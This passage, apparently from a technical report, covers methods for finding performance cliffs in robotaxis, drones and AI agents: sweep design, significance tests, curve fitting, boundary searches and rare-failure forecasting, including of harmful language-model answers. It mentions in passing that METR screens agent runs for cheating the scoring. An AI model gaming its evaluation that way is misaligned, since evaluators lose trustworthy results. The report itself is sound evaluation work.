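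When a single car can't detect whether a junction is clear, waiting is usually safer than proceeding. Waymo defends its cars' caution on these grounds, and told KQED that the cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. Industry insiders quoted by FintecDaily defended Baidu similarly, suggesting that its cars in Wuhan had probably run a safety self-check and stopped by design. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

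But whether a stop is safe depends on where the car stops. Smith argues that a car that stops in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as fully driverless. The rear-end collisions in Wuhan support that concern. The harm also grows with the number of stopped cars, because traffic can usually get around one, but dozens can close the streets that an ambulance needs. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspect that the designers of Baidu's safe stop had not allowed for many cars stopping at once.

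Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and that they worked in smaller outages. It kept the same policy as its fleet grew, until a large outage produced more requests than the agents could answer.

### Fixes and new rules

Waymo has since updated its cars to recognize when they are in a blackout area, so that they send fewer confirmation requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which should let managers act before a backlog builds. At a city hearing in March 2026, it described a triage system for urgent problems and extra staffing for surges. It would not say how many people it had added or how many operating cars each agent covers.

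Asking for help less often reduces the load but also removes a human check. The effect on safety depends on how good that check was. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a human agent gave it wrong information.

San Francisco wants the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises, with requirements that increase with fleet size. Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The law should fix the hotline, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an agent.

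The new California reports on immobilised cars won't reveal much about such waits either, because they leave out cars that drive on by themselves, and in December cars did so after over 96% of the long stops. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims the details are confidential, and the city can't see how long the stops lasted or where they happened.

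A mandatory national standard in China, in final draft since June 2026, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. The United States still had no federal safety law for driverless cars in May, according to Fortune (2026).

### Testing a fleet instead of a car

A tester who sends one car to a traffic light that has lost power will find a human agent free, because no other car needs one. Repeating the test 3,000 times doesn't show what happens when agents are overloaded, since the queue is empty every time. The 3/n rule for failure-free runs assumes that failures are independent, but in a blackout they have a common cause. The complexity to increase in testing is therefore the number of cars that need help at once.

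A company could test this without blocking any streets by sending simulated requests from hundreds of cars to its human agents and increasing the rate until waits exceed two minutes. Plotting wait time against request rate would also show how much warning managers get. The test would be more informative at the week's lowest staffing level than with a full team that knows it is coming.

The simulation should include lost communications, because emergencies can cut the connection as well as disable traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource blamed poor local connectivity for some of the delays. Waymo's later filing mentions only the volume of requests. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds somewhere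 to pull over. A fleet test would check whether a hundred cars can do that in the same few streets while some block others and the retrieval crews are stuck in the same traffic.

Power cuts also bring police officers into junctions to direct traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 partly because of problems at junctions where police were directing traffic. A test with dark signals alone would therefore be too easy.

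According to Smart Cities Dive, Koopman called the December failure "entirely foreseeable". Two months before the failure, Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had urged regulators to verify that companies were ready for an emergency before one happened. Their list of problems to plan for included lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. But even a good drill covers only the shared causes its designers think of. A drill built around dark traffic signals, for example, would have missed the flat batteries of 4 July.

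## Measuring success across levels of difficulty

The procedure is much the same whether the tester is raising the number of cars that need help or the number of facts in a puzzle. The tester varies one source of complexity and keeps everything else fixed. They first measure success at a few widely spaced levels, including some harder than any expected in use, to find roughly where it falls. They then test more levels in that range to see how steep the fall is.

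### Designing the sweep

When testers vary the number of steps in a task, it is hard to keep everything else fixed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps as the other, and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. The longer version also had longer lists in its prompt, and these seem to account for the largest part of the loss. Padding the short version's prompt to the same length would separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the number of steps.

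The system also has to reach the difficulty level the tester sets. In the drone studies that Karhunen and colleagues reviewed, one drone with a target speed of 20 m/s reached only 12.5 m/s, and another with a target of 6 m/s flew at about 4.5 m/s. Plotting success against target speed would overstate how fast both drones flew. Karhunen and colleagues want every study to report the speed achieved, the tree density and the success rate over repeated flights.

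The runs at each level should cover different tasks, because repeats of one task aren't independent. Zhao notes that when agents repeated a task in METR's data, the runs all agreed 83% of the time, while independent runs would have done so about 60% of the time. Song and Cai used ten variants of each of ten puzzle types for the 100 runs at each point of their grid.

Evaluators also have to check why runs passed or failed. METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all, then looks for runs where the agent cheated the scoring or had too small a token budget. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

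A pilot can be much smaller. Song and Cai used ten runs per level in theirs, which is enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 10% one.

### Testing whether a drop is a cliff

Suppose that 95 of 100 runs succeed at one level and 40 of 100 succeed at the next. The observed drop is 55 percentage points, but chance may have exaggerated it. Song and Cai's test asks whether the true drop is more than 30 points, and accepts at most a 1% risk of concluding that it is when it isn't. A simplified version of their statistic is

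T = (p₁ − p₂ − 0.30) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The numerator is how far the observed drop exceeds 30 points, and the denominator is the standard error of the drop. In this example T is 0.25 / 0.054, or about 4.7. The drop passes the test because T is well above the critical value of 2.33, which a standard normal variable exceeds only 1% of the time.

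With the same success rates but only 15 runs per level, the standard error grows to 0.138 and T falls to about 1.8. The test then can't establish a cliff, though there may well be one. If the true rates are 95% and 40%, a tester needs about 70 runs per level for a 90% chance of establishing the cliff.

The full version, the Miettinen–Nurminen test, replaces the rates under the square root with the best-fitting pair exactly 30 points apart (87% and 57% here). This matters most when every run succeeds at one level and every run fails at the next, because the simple formula would then give a standard error of zero. In the example, the full statistic is about 4.2 with 100 runs and 1.6 with 15, so the conclusions don't change.

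Whether a test finds a cliff also depends on the spacing of the levels. As the section on state tracking explained, a steady decline can look like a cliff when the levels are far apart. Close spacing can also hide a real cliff. The steep system in the first section fell from 95% at level 17 to 5% at level 23, but it never lost more than 25 points from one level to the next. A tester who compared only adjacent whole levels would never find a cliff, however many runs they made. Comparing level 17 with level 20 would reveal a 45-point drop. Testers should therefore choose the gap between compared levels before testing starts, and match it to the largest change in conditions that could occur without warning.

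Testing many pairs of levels raises the risk of a false alarm. A four-by-four grid has 24 neighbouring pairs, and if every true drop were exactly 30 points, the chance of at least one false alarm could be around one in five. Song and Cai's main results still held after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Remeasuring the steepest drop with fresh runs is also worthwhile, because the largest of several noisy drops is usually an overestimate.

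### What a fitted curve can show

A fitted curve uses the results from every level at once. To choose between curves of different shapes, Mittal used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting curve of a given shape, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower score is better, and an extra parameter lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty for adding it. A geometric curve has one parameter, the per-step reliability, and a straight line has two. A threshold has three: the success rate before the fall, the rate after it, and the location of the fall.

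In this invented example, an agent makes 100 runs at each horizon. It succeeds 99 times at 2 steps, 98 times at 4 and 96 times at 8. At 40 steps, shown in the last column, the agent succeeds 5 times.

| Curve | Parameters | AIC for 2 to 8 steps | AIC with 40 steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1 | 66.4 | 189 |
| Straight line | 2 | 68.4 | 125 |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7 | 112 |

On the short tasks, all three curves fit almost equally well, and the geometric curve ranks first only because it has the fewest parameters. When fitted to those tasks, the geometric curve predicts 82% success at 40 steps and the straight line predicts 80%. The threshold curve could predict anything, because no run has yet gone past the point where success drops. Adding the 40-step results reverses the ranking.

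The geometric curve also did best in most of Mittal's comparisons, some of which involved strong models whose success barely declined over the range tested. If Mittal's curves had about as many parameters as these, part of the geometric curve's advantage may just be due to its simplicity.

Testers can also compare curves by cross-validation, which means fitting each curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. In March 2026 METR did this for its time-horizon data, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, though several other shapes did about as well. Giving each model its own slope added more noise than information, so these data are weak evidence that any one model's success rate falls more steeply than another's.

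Switching between reasonable curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7.

Even a curve that fits well doesn't show why agents fail. Ord had suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task, but concluded in 2026 from newer fits that the risk declines as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the fits can't support this conclusion, because pooling tasks of different difficulty flattens the curve just as a declining risk would, even if the risk within each task is constant. A pooled logistic curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising risk within tasks whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 meets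 this condition, with an 80% horizon of about one hour and a 50% horizon of about twelve hours.

Repeated runs can help show whether agents fail consistently on certain tasks or unpredictably on all of them. Suppose agents succeed in half of all runs on tasks of a given length. If they always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If every task is a coin toss, both will succeed only 25% of the time. Zhao derives a formula that uses the agreement between runs to estimate whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. But the estimate assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and that assumption failed in all four of Zhao's experiments.

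### Halving and adaptive sampling

Suppose that an agent succeeds at level 5 and fails at level 40. Testing every level from 6 to 40 would take 35 sets of runs. Repeated halving takes at most six. The tester tries the middle level, keeps whichever half contains the fall, and repeats. If the fall lies between 14 and 15, the search goes as follows:

| Level tested | Result | Fall must lie between |
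|---|---|---|
| 22 | Mostly fails | 5 and 22 |
| 13 | Mostly succeeds | 13 and 22 |
| 17 | Mostly fails | 13 and 17 |
| 15 | Mostly fails | 13 and 15 |
| 14 | Mostly succeeds | 14 and 15 |

At 100 runs per level, this search takes 500 runs instead of 3,500. Also cutting the number of runs per level is risky, because misjudging one level sends the search permanently into the wrong half. An agent with a true success rate of 65% will fail more often than it succeeds in about one in nine sets of 15 runs, but in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 100.

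Halving also assumes that success only falls as complexity rises, but some of Mittal's models did better on longer chains than on shorter ones. A robot might fail at levels 10 to 12, recover from 13 to 30, and fail again from 31 upwards. The search would test levels 22, 31, 26, 28, 29 and 30, report a single fall between 30 and 31, and miss the failures at levels 10 to 12. Testing should therefore start with a coarse grid and use halving only inside the interval where the grid shows a fall. This can still miss a dip narrower than the grid's spacing.

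Testers can borrow the staircase method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive things like faint sounds. In a hearing test, each correct answer makes the next sound fainter, and each miss makes it louder. For an agent, the tester raises the complexity level after a success and lowers it after a failure, so the level hovers around the point where the agent succeeds half the time. To find the level for a higher success rate, the tester can require several successes in a row before each rise. With two in a row, the level settles where p² = 0.5, which is a success rate of 71%. Requiring seven in a row gives a rate of about 90%.

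After each run, active learning software updates its estimate of where performance drops and picks the test expected to be most informative. If the response curve is logistic with a known width, the information a run gives about the location of the drop is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success at the level tested. This is 0.25 where success is 50% and 0.0475 where it is 95%, so a run at the easier level gives only about a fifth as much information.

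In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated agents' abilities from a few tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which an average evaluation costs $350 to $500. They treated 30 combinations of model and harness as new, and based their starting guess for each on how its model had performed with other harnesses and its harness with other models. Before any tasks were run, that guess was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage of starting with the guess had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

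Testing only at difficulty levels where success is near 50% quickly locates a drop in performance but reveals little about its width, because steep and gradual curves both pass through 50% at their midpoint. The most efficient way to estimate both the location and width of a logistic curve is to put half the runs where success is about 82% and half where it is about 18%. The tester doesn't know those difficulty levels in advance, so they have to find the midpoint first and then test on either side of it.

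### One difficulty scale for tasks and agents

Many benchmarks have no complexity level to turn up. Real software problems, for instance, differ in dozens of ways at once. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works out how difficult each task is from the record of who solved it. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

where θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance on a task that matches its ability, 73% on a task one unit easier and 27% on a task one unit harder.

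This is the logistic response curve from the first section, with β as the complexity level, θ as the midpoint and the width fixed at 1. Every agent therefore gets an equally steep curve, whatever its results. To find cliffs, a tester should use the model to rank the tasks and then plot each agent's actual success rates against that ranking.

The units on this scale are arbitrary, because only the difference between θ and β affects the prediction. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives the units a meaning by relating difficulty to the time a person needs for the task.

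Ge and colleagues extended the method to tasks that no agent has attempted. They predicted a task's difficulty from its description, the code it involves, the reference solution and the tests. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows an upper bound, from a model that had access to the results it was predicting.

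| What was new | Simple baseline | Ge and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.57–0.64 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.91 |
| A pairing of known model and known harness | 0.84–0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |

These scores make the difficulty predictions look better than they are. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, analysed 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and found that giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so many results can be predicted just from knowing which agent made the attempt. Ge and colleagues' baseline does roughly this, so the fair measure of their method is its gain over the baseline in the first column.

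Krsteski and Meyer checked how well predictions of difficulty ranked the tasks within each benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 0 for guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. In a similar comparison, the predictions put two tasks in the right order 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unfamiliar ones, where a coin toss would get 50%. The predictions are good enough to decide which new tasks to run first, but far too imprecise to locate a cliff. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting difficulty takes about a twenty-fifth of the text processing needed to measure it by running agents.

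Prediction errors can also help identify faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Agents solved one task with necessary information missing from its description only 9% of the time, though its predicted difficulty was about average. If flawed tasks are concentrated at the hard end of a scale, success will drop there for reasons unrelated to complexity, as it did with the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles.

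A single difficulty scale may also be too simple. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested whether one underlying ability governs all planning tasks and reports evidence for two. If so, an agent can be strong on one kind of task and weak on another with the same overall difficulty score. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using 18 separate scales. They also rate tasks against written criteria, so a task's rating doesn't change when stronger agents arrive.

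### When two kinds of complexity interact

Suppose a system fails whenever two complexity levels add up to more than 10. A tester who raises either level from 1 to 8 while keeping the other at 1 will see no failures, but the system fails when both are at 6. Song and Cai's room-navigation task had a similar slanted boundary between success and failure, and the Helsinki drone struggled only when both speed and tree density were high.

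A full grid catches such combinations, but its size grows quickly. With four levels each, two kinds of complexity need 16 combinations and five need 1,024. At 100 runs per combination, the larger grid would take over 100,000 runs. Testing only the lowest and highest level of each kind cuts the 1,024 combinations to 32. This can show that some kinds of complexity make each other worse, but not the level at which success starts to fall.

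With two factors, halving works well along each row of the grid. The tester fixes the first factor at four values and, for each, searches along the second for the point where success falls. If the second factor runs from 5 to 40, this takes at most 24 sets of runs instead of 140, and the four points trace the boundary.

Song and Cai used a full grid only for the two factors they thought most important, the number of facts and the number of conditions per action. They varied other factors separately, including the length of the task and the number of actions to choose from. Length had a significant effect, but the number of actions had no clear effect. This was a reasonable way to limit the number of tests, but extra actions could still matter when the state is large.

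### Benchmarks that are too easy

Evaluators can't find a performance cliff that lies beyond the hardest task they have. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. METR had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't solve, so the interval around the model's time horizon was wide.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 computer security tasks, was still hard enough to measure stronger agents than those tested. A Rasch model of the results estimated that 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) were above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent should solve each of them less than half the time. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agents were 77%, 61% and 42%, so the benchmark separates the tiers and also covers the range where the best one starts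 to fail. Tasks that no agent ever solved are less useful, because their results can't distinguish a task slightly out of reach from one that is broken.

A benchmark can also have too few tasks in the high-success range, where a buyer most needs precision. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The 3/n rule also requires 300 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99% reliability. In March 2026, METR's entire suite had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

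## Searching large scenario spaces for failure boundaries

A grid of tests is practical for two kinds of complexity and difficult for five, but a driving scenario can have dozens. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes each test with 29 settings, covering the weather, the road and what the car's object detector reports. Trying only two values of each would give about 537 million combinations. At about five minutes per simulation, running them one after another would take some 5,000 years.

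Testers therefore use search programs that choose each new test based on earlier results. In *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) distinguish three goals: finding scenarios in which the system fails, estimating how often it fails under the mix of conditions expected in use, and locating the failure boundary, which is the border between the scenarios the system handles and those it doesn't. Testers can't work out how common crashes are from a thousand simulated crashes, or where failures happen from the failure rate alone.

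Of these, the boundary takes the most computation to find. It is a point when one kind of complexity varies, a line when two vary, and a 28-dimensional surface when 29 vary. Marking ten positions along each dimension of that surface would take 10²⁸ points. Zhong and colleagues call this exponential growth the main challenge, and name only one boundary study among the 32 papers they reviewed. In practice, a boundary search returns scattered points near the boundary.

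### Pairs of nearly identical states

One way to find such points is to look for two almost identical situations, one that the system handles and one that it doesn't. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, a tool that does this for a simulated car. GenBo takes a driving model, a simulator and a track that the model already completes without trouble, and changes only the car's starting position, direction and speed. A start counts as a success if the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds.

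GenBo starts with an ordinary state from a well-driven lap and a slightly altered copy. If the car succeeds from both, GenBo makes the pair harder several times in a row by moving the car off centre, turning it or speeding it up. It then tests the hardest pair. If the car fails from both states, GenBo does a binary search through the sequence until it finds a pair where the car succeeds from one state and fails from the other. The two states must be within 40 cm, 3 km/h and about 7° of each other. In one pair, the car kept its lane when it started at 24 km/h but left it when it started at 27 km/h.

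Biagiola and Tonella tested GenBo on four versions of a lane-keeping network and on an autopilot with perfect knowledge of the track. Each search used at most 400 simulations, plus repeats to confirm the pairs. GenBo found an average of 6.1 pairs per search, versus 1.8 for a simple evolutionary search that kept whichever state made the car drift further. They did not compare GenBo with random search, so it is unclear how hard the pairs would be to find by chance.

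All four networks completed the training track, so an ordinary test could not have separated them, but comparing them in pairs did. The weakest network succeeded from only 17% of the states where the best had just succeeded, while the best succeeded from 98% of the states where the weakest had failed. Retraining the best network with expert driving from states where it had failed raised its average success rate on eight unfamiliar tracks from 19% to 33%.

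The pairs are unstable because the simulator doesn't behave the same way every time. Biagiola and Tonella required a new pair to hold up in two of three repeats, but then kept any pair that held up at least once in ten further repeats. Some of their pairs may therefore be two states with similar, middling chances of success.

A pair also doesn't show that there is a cliff. The steep and gradual systems from the first section both succeed half the time at level 20, so in either system, one run at level 20 and one at level 21 will have different outcomes 50% of the time. To measure how steep the fall is, a tester has to repeat runs at several points on a line through the pair.

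### Cooperative search for a probabilistic boundary

Sharifi and colleagues object to boundary pairs for a related reason. A single failure can turn up in a region where the system nearly always succeeds, and a pair found there is nowhere near the border that matters. They define the boundary by proportion instead, as the edge of the region where more than 10% of scenarios are unsafe. Their search program, MLCSHE, scores each scenario by how far the share of unsafe tests around it could be from that threshold:

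score = max(|U − 0.1|, |L − 0.1|) / 0.9

L and U are the lower and upper limits of the Wilson interval for the share of nearby tests that are unsafe, and a lower score is better. If 2 of 20 nearby tests are unsafe, the interval is 3% to 30% and the score is 0.22. If 20 of 200 are unsafe, the interval is 7% to 15% and the score is 0.055. The share is 10% in both cases, but the larger sample is better evidence that the scenario is near the boundary.

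MLCSHE splits the 29 settings into two groups and evolves a population for each. One population holds driving scenarios, defined by seven settings such as the road, the time of day and the number of pedestrians. The other holds invented reports from the object detector, defined by 22 settings for the type, timing and position of up to two obstacles. The program combines members of both populations, simulates the combinations and scores them. It then mixes and mutates the best members of each population to make the next generation, and keeps a small, varied archive of good members.

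Sharifi and colleagues ran the searches on Pylot, an open-source self-driving program, in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. Each search could use up to 1,300 simulations, or about two and a half days of computing, and they repeated it ten times. The table gives the average number of clearly different boundary scenarios each method found.

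| Score required | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Below 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Below 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| Below 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

No method could have passed the strictest requirement, because a score below 0.01 requires over 4,000 tests around a single scenario, three times the whole test budget.

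The comparison is also biased towards the guided searches. Random search scatters its tests, so even a scenario exactly on the boundary has few neighbours and gets a poor score. Guided searches cluster their tests, which narrows the intervals. But the Wilson interval assumes independent samples, and a guided search uses earlier results to choose its samples.

Because the detector reports are invented, the boundary shows which detector errors would be dangerous in which scenarios, whatever detector the car uses. This helps in designing a monitor. To predict where a particular car will start to fail, a tester would also need to know which of those errors the car's detector makes, and how often.

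### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who speeds up, slows down and turns. Almost any system will fail if its surroundings behave strangely enough, since an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how probable each disturbance is. A search agent then picks disturbances x₁ to x_T to maximise

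p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure

The agent learns by trial and error. At every step its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances give it a lower reward. It gets a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran the search for 2,000 iterations on each of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters and found a failure in 18. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

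The search steered the aircraft towards dangerous situations, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly six million randomly generated encounters, a later prototype failed about 0.017% of the time.

With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues generated these encounters differently from the two-aircraft ones, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of a third aircraft. But one of the failures could not have happened with only two. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation.

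The method can also compare two systems by looking for encounters in which only one fails. Across 2,700 starting encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 in which ACAS X failed and the older system did not, and 39 in which only the older system failed. This comparison is useful after a software update because a new version can be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used a similar search to find scenes in which two crowd-crossing robots behave most differently. People who watched those scenes picked the better robot 95% of the time, compared with 54% for people who watched unguided examples.

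In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. They compared the original search, which builds a tree of possible sequences, with a neural network trained to choose disturbances. They report that the network always needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but their results table gives 43% for one of the three scenarios (800,000 steps against 1.85 million). They also multiplied the tree search's steps by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that, the tree search needed only about 18,500 steps in that scenario, fewer than the network, though the network still needed fewer in the other two.

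Koren and colleagues counted any collision as a failure, so the three scenarios included two in which the pedestrian was to blame. The third revealed a real design fault in the car, which ignored people until they stepped into the road.

The search can also get stuck when an agent is rewarded for choosing likely disturbances, because it may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) describe this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to a collision helps, but some kinds of failure have no obvious distance to measure. Their method, based on Go-Explore, found failures without that reward in scenarios where other learned searches found none.

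Lee and colleagues note that when a search finds no failures, there may be none or the search may have missed them. The accuracy of the likelihoods also depends on the model used to calculate them. For example, the aircraft simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots get, so the sudden manoeuvres that led to some of its failures are even rarer in reality than it predicted.

### Newer searches

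Recent work has made the results of such searches easier to use. A single fault may account for all 500 crashes that a search finds, so *Dynasto* (2026) removes duplicates and groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events, such as when each car braked. *LAST-V2X* (2026) tests safety software that relies on messages between vehicles. It ranks the scenarios that didn't fail by how close they came to failing, measured as the time between the correction of wrong information and the car's next decision. It then alters the eight most promising scenarios to create new ones. When one fails, the program removes every part that isn't necessary to reproduce the failure.

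*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that forecasts risk during a drive and concentrates tests where the forecast risk is high. The method found more near misses than random selection did and helped an existing test generator expose more failures.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) comes closest to measuring a response curve. It narrows a gap in simulated traffic step by step and records whether a driving system tries to drive through. One system, TFv6, stops attempting the gap at a clear width, which the paper reports with an interval. A car that forces its way through can earn a higher driving score than one that stops, so the usual score could hide this boundary. The test used only three random versions of the traffic, and the width at which a car stops attempting the gap may differ from the width at which it would crash.

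All these searches miss failures that depend on settings the testers didn't include. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that testers usually choose the settings themselves instead of taking them from crash records. A search over tree density and speed would never have found the leaf clouds that stopped the drones in Helsinki, because nobody would have included leaves as a setting.

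### Estimating rare failures

Finding a failure is only half the job if the tester has to say how often it will happen. With ordinary random tests, a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs takes about a million runs to see ten times. Importance sampling gets there faster by running dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each failure counts with the weight

weight = p(x) / q(x)

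where p(x) is how often condition x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the tester runs it.

Suppose that 0.1% of trips are in dense fog, that a car fails on 1% of those, and that it never fails otherwise. A tester who runs 2,000 trips, half of them in fog, will see about ten failures. Each is weighted by the real share of foggy trips divided by their share in the test, or 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000. This matches the true rate, and seeing ten failures on ordinary trips would have taken about a million runs. But if the car also fails in heavy snow and the tester never runs snow, the estimate will be too low and the tester won't be able to tell from the data.

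Splitting divides a rare failure into a chain of more common stages. A tester might start 1,000 runs and save the simulator's state in each one that comes within 20 m of another car. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states, and the tester saves the state in each one that comes within 10 m, and so on down to a collision. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six stages, the tester estimates the probability of a collision as 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from 6,000 partial runs. Sharifi and colleagues describe neural bridge sampling, a refined version that gives better estimates than plain random sampling.

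Splitting depends on near misses. If a car's tracking software crashes when the 65th object appears, the car may go from driving perfectly to not driving at all without any close calls, so the early stages of splitting give no information about the failure. Searches guided by distance or time margins have the same weakness. This is a problem because cliffs are dangerous when performance drops without near misses.

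*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises a different concern, which is that both methods cause many failures on purpose. That is harmless in a driving simulator but may not be when an AI agent has access to real systems. The alternative is to forecast severe failures from milder results.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a test set to rarer harmful answers. A model that refuses a request once may still comply in one attempt out of 10,000, so Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each request in the test set. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests exceeding a given score tends to fall linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to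 estimate the share of requests that would exceed even higher scores.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the worst request by the same factor. If the worst request in 100 has p = 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.1%, then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the forecast p for the worst request in 100,000 is about 2%.

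Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

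### Why a smooth forecast can miss a cliff

The straight line is reliable only if the test set contains every kind of request that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum show what happens when it doesn't. Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a kind the model handles badly. A test set of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, while a million inputs after deployment will include about ten. The line then describes the ordinary inputs correctly but gives no information about the worst ones.

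They found the same error with real prompts. On user messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Even a better formula can't always predict failures from success rates in simpler environments. The crowd robots with and without a cap on their inputs had identical success rates with up to 15 people, so any formula based on those rates would give both the same forecast. With 17 people, their success rates differed by 69 percentage points, so that forecast would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

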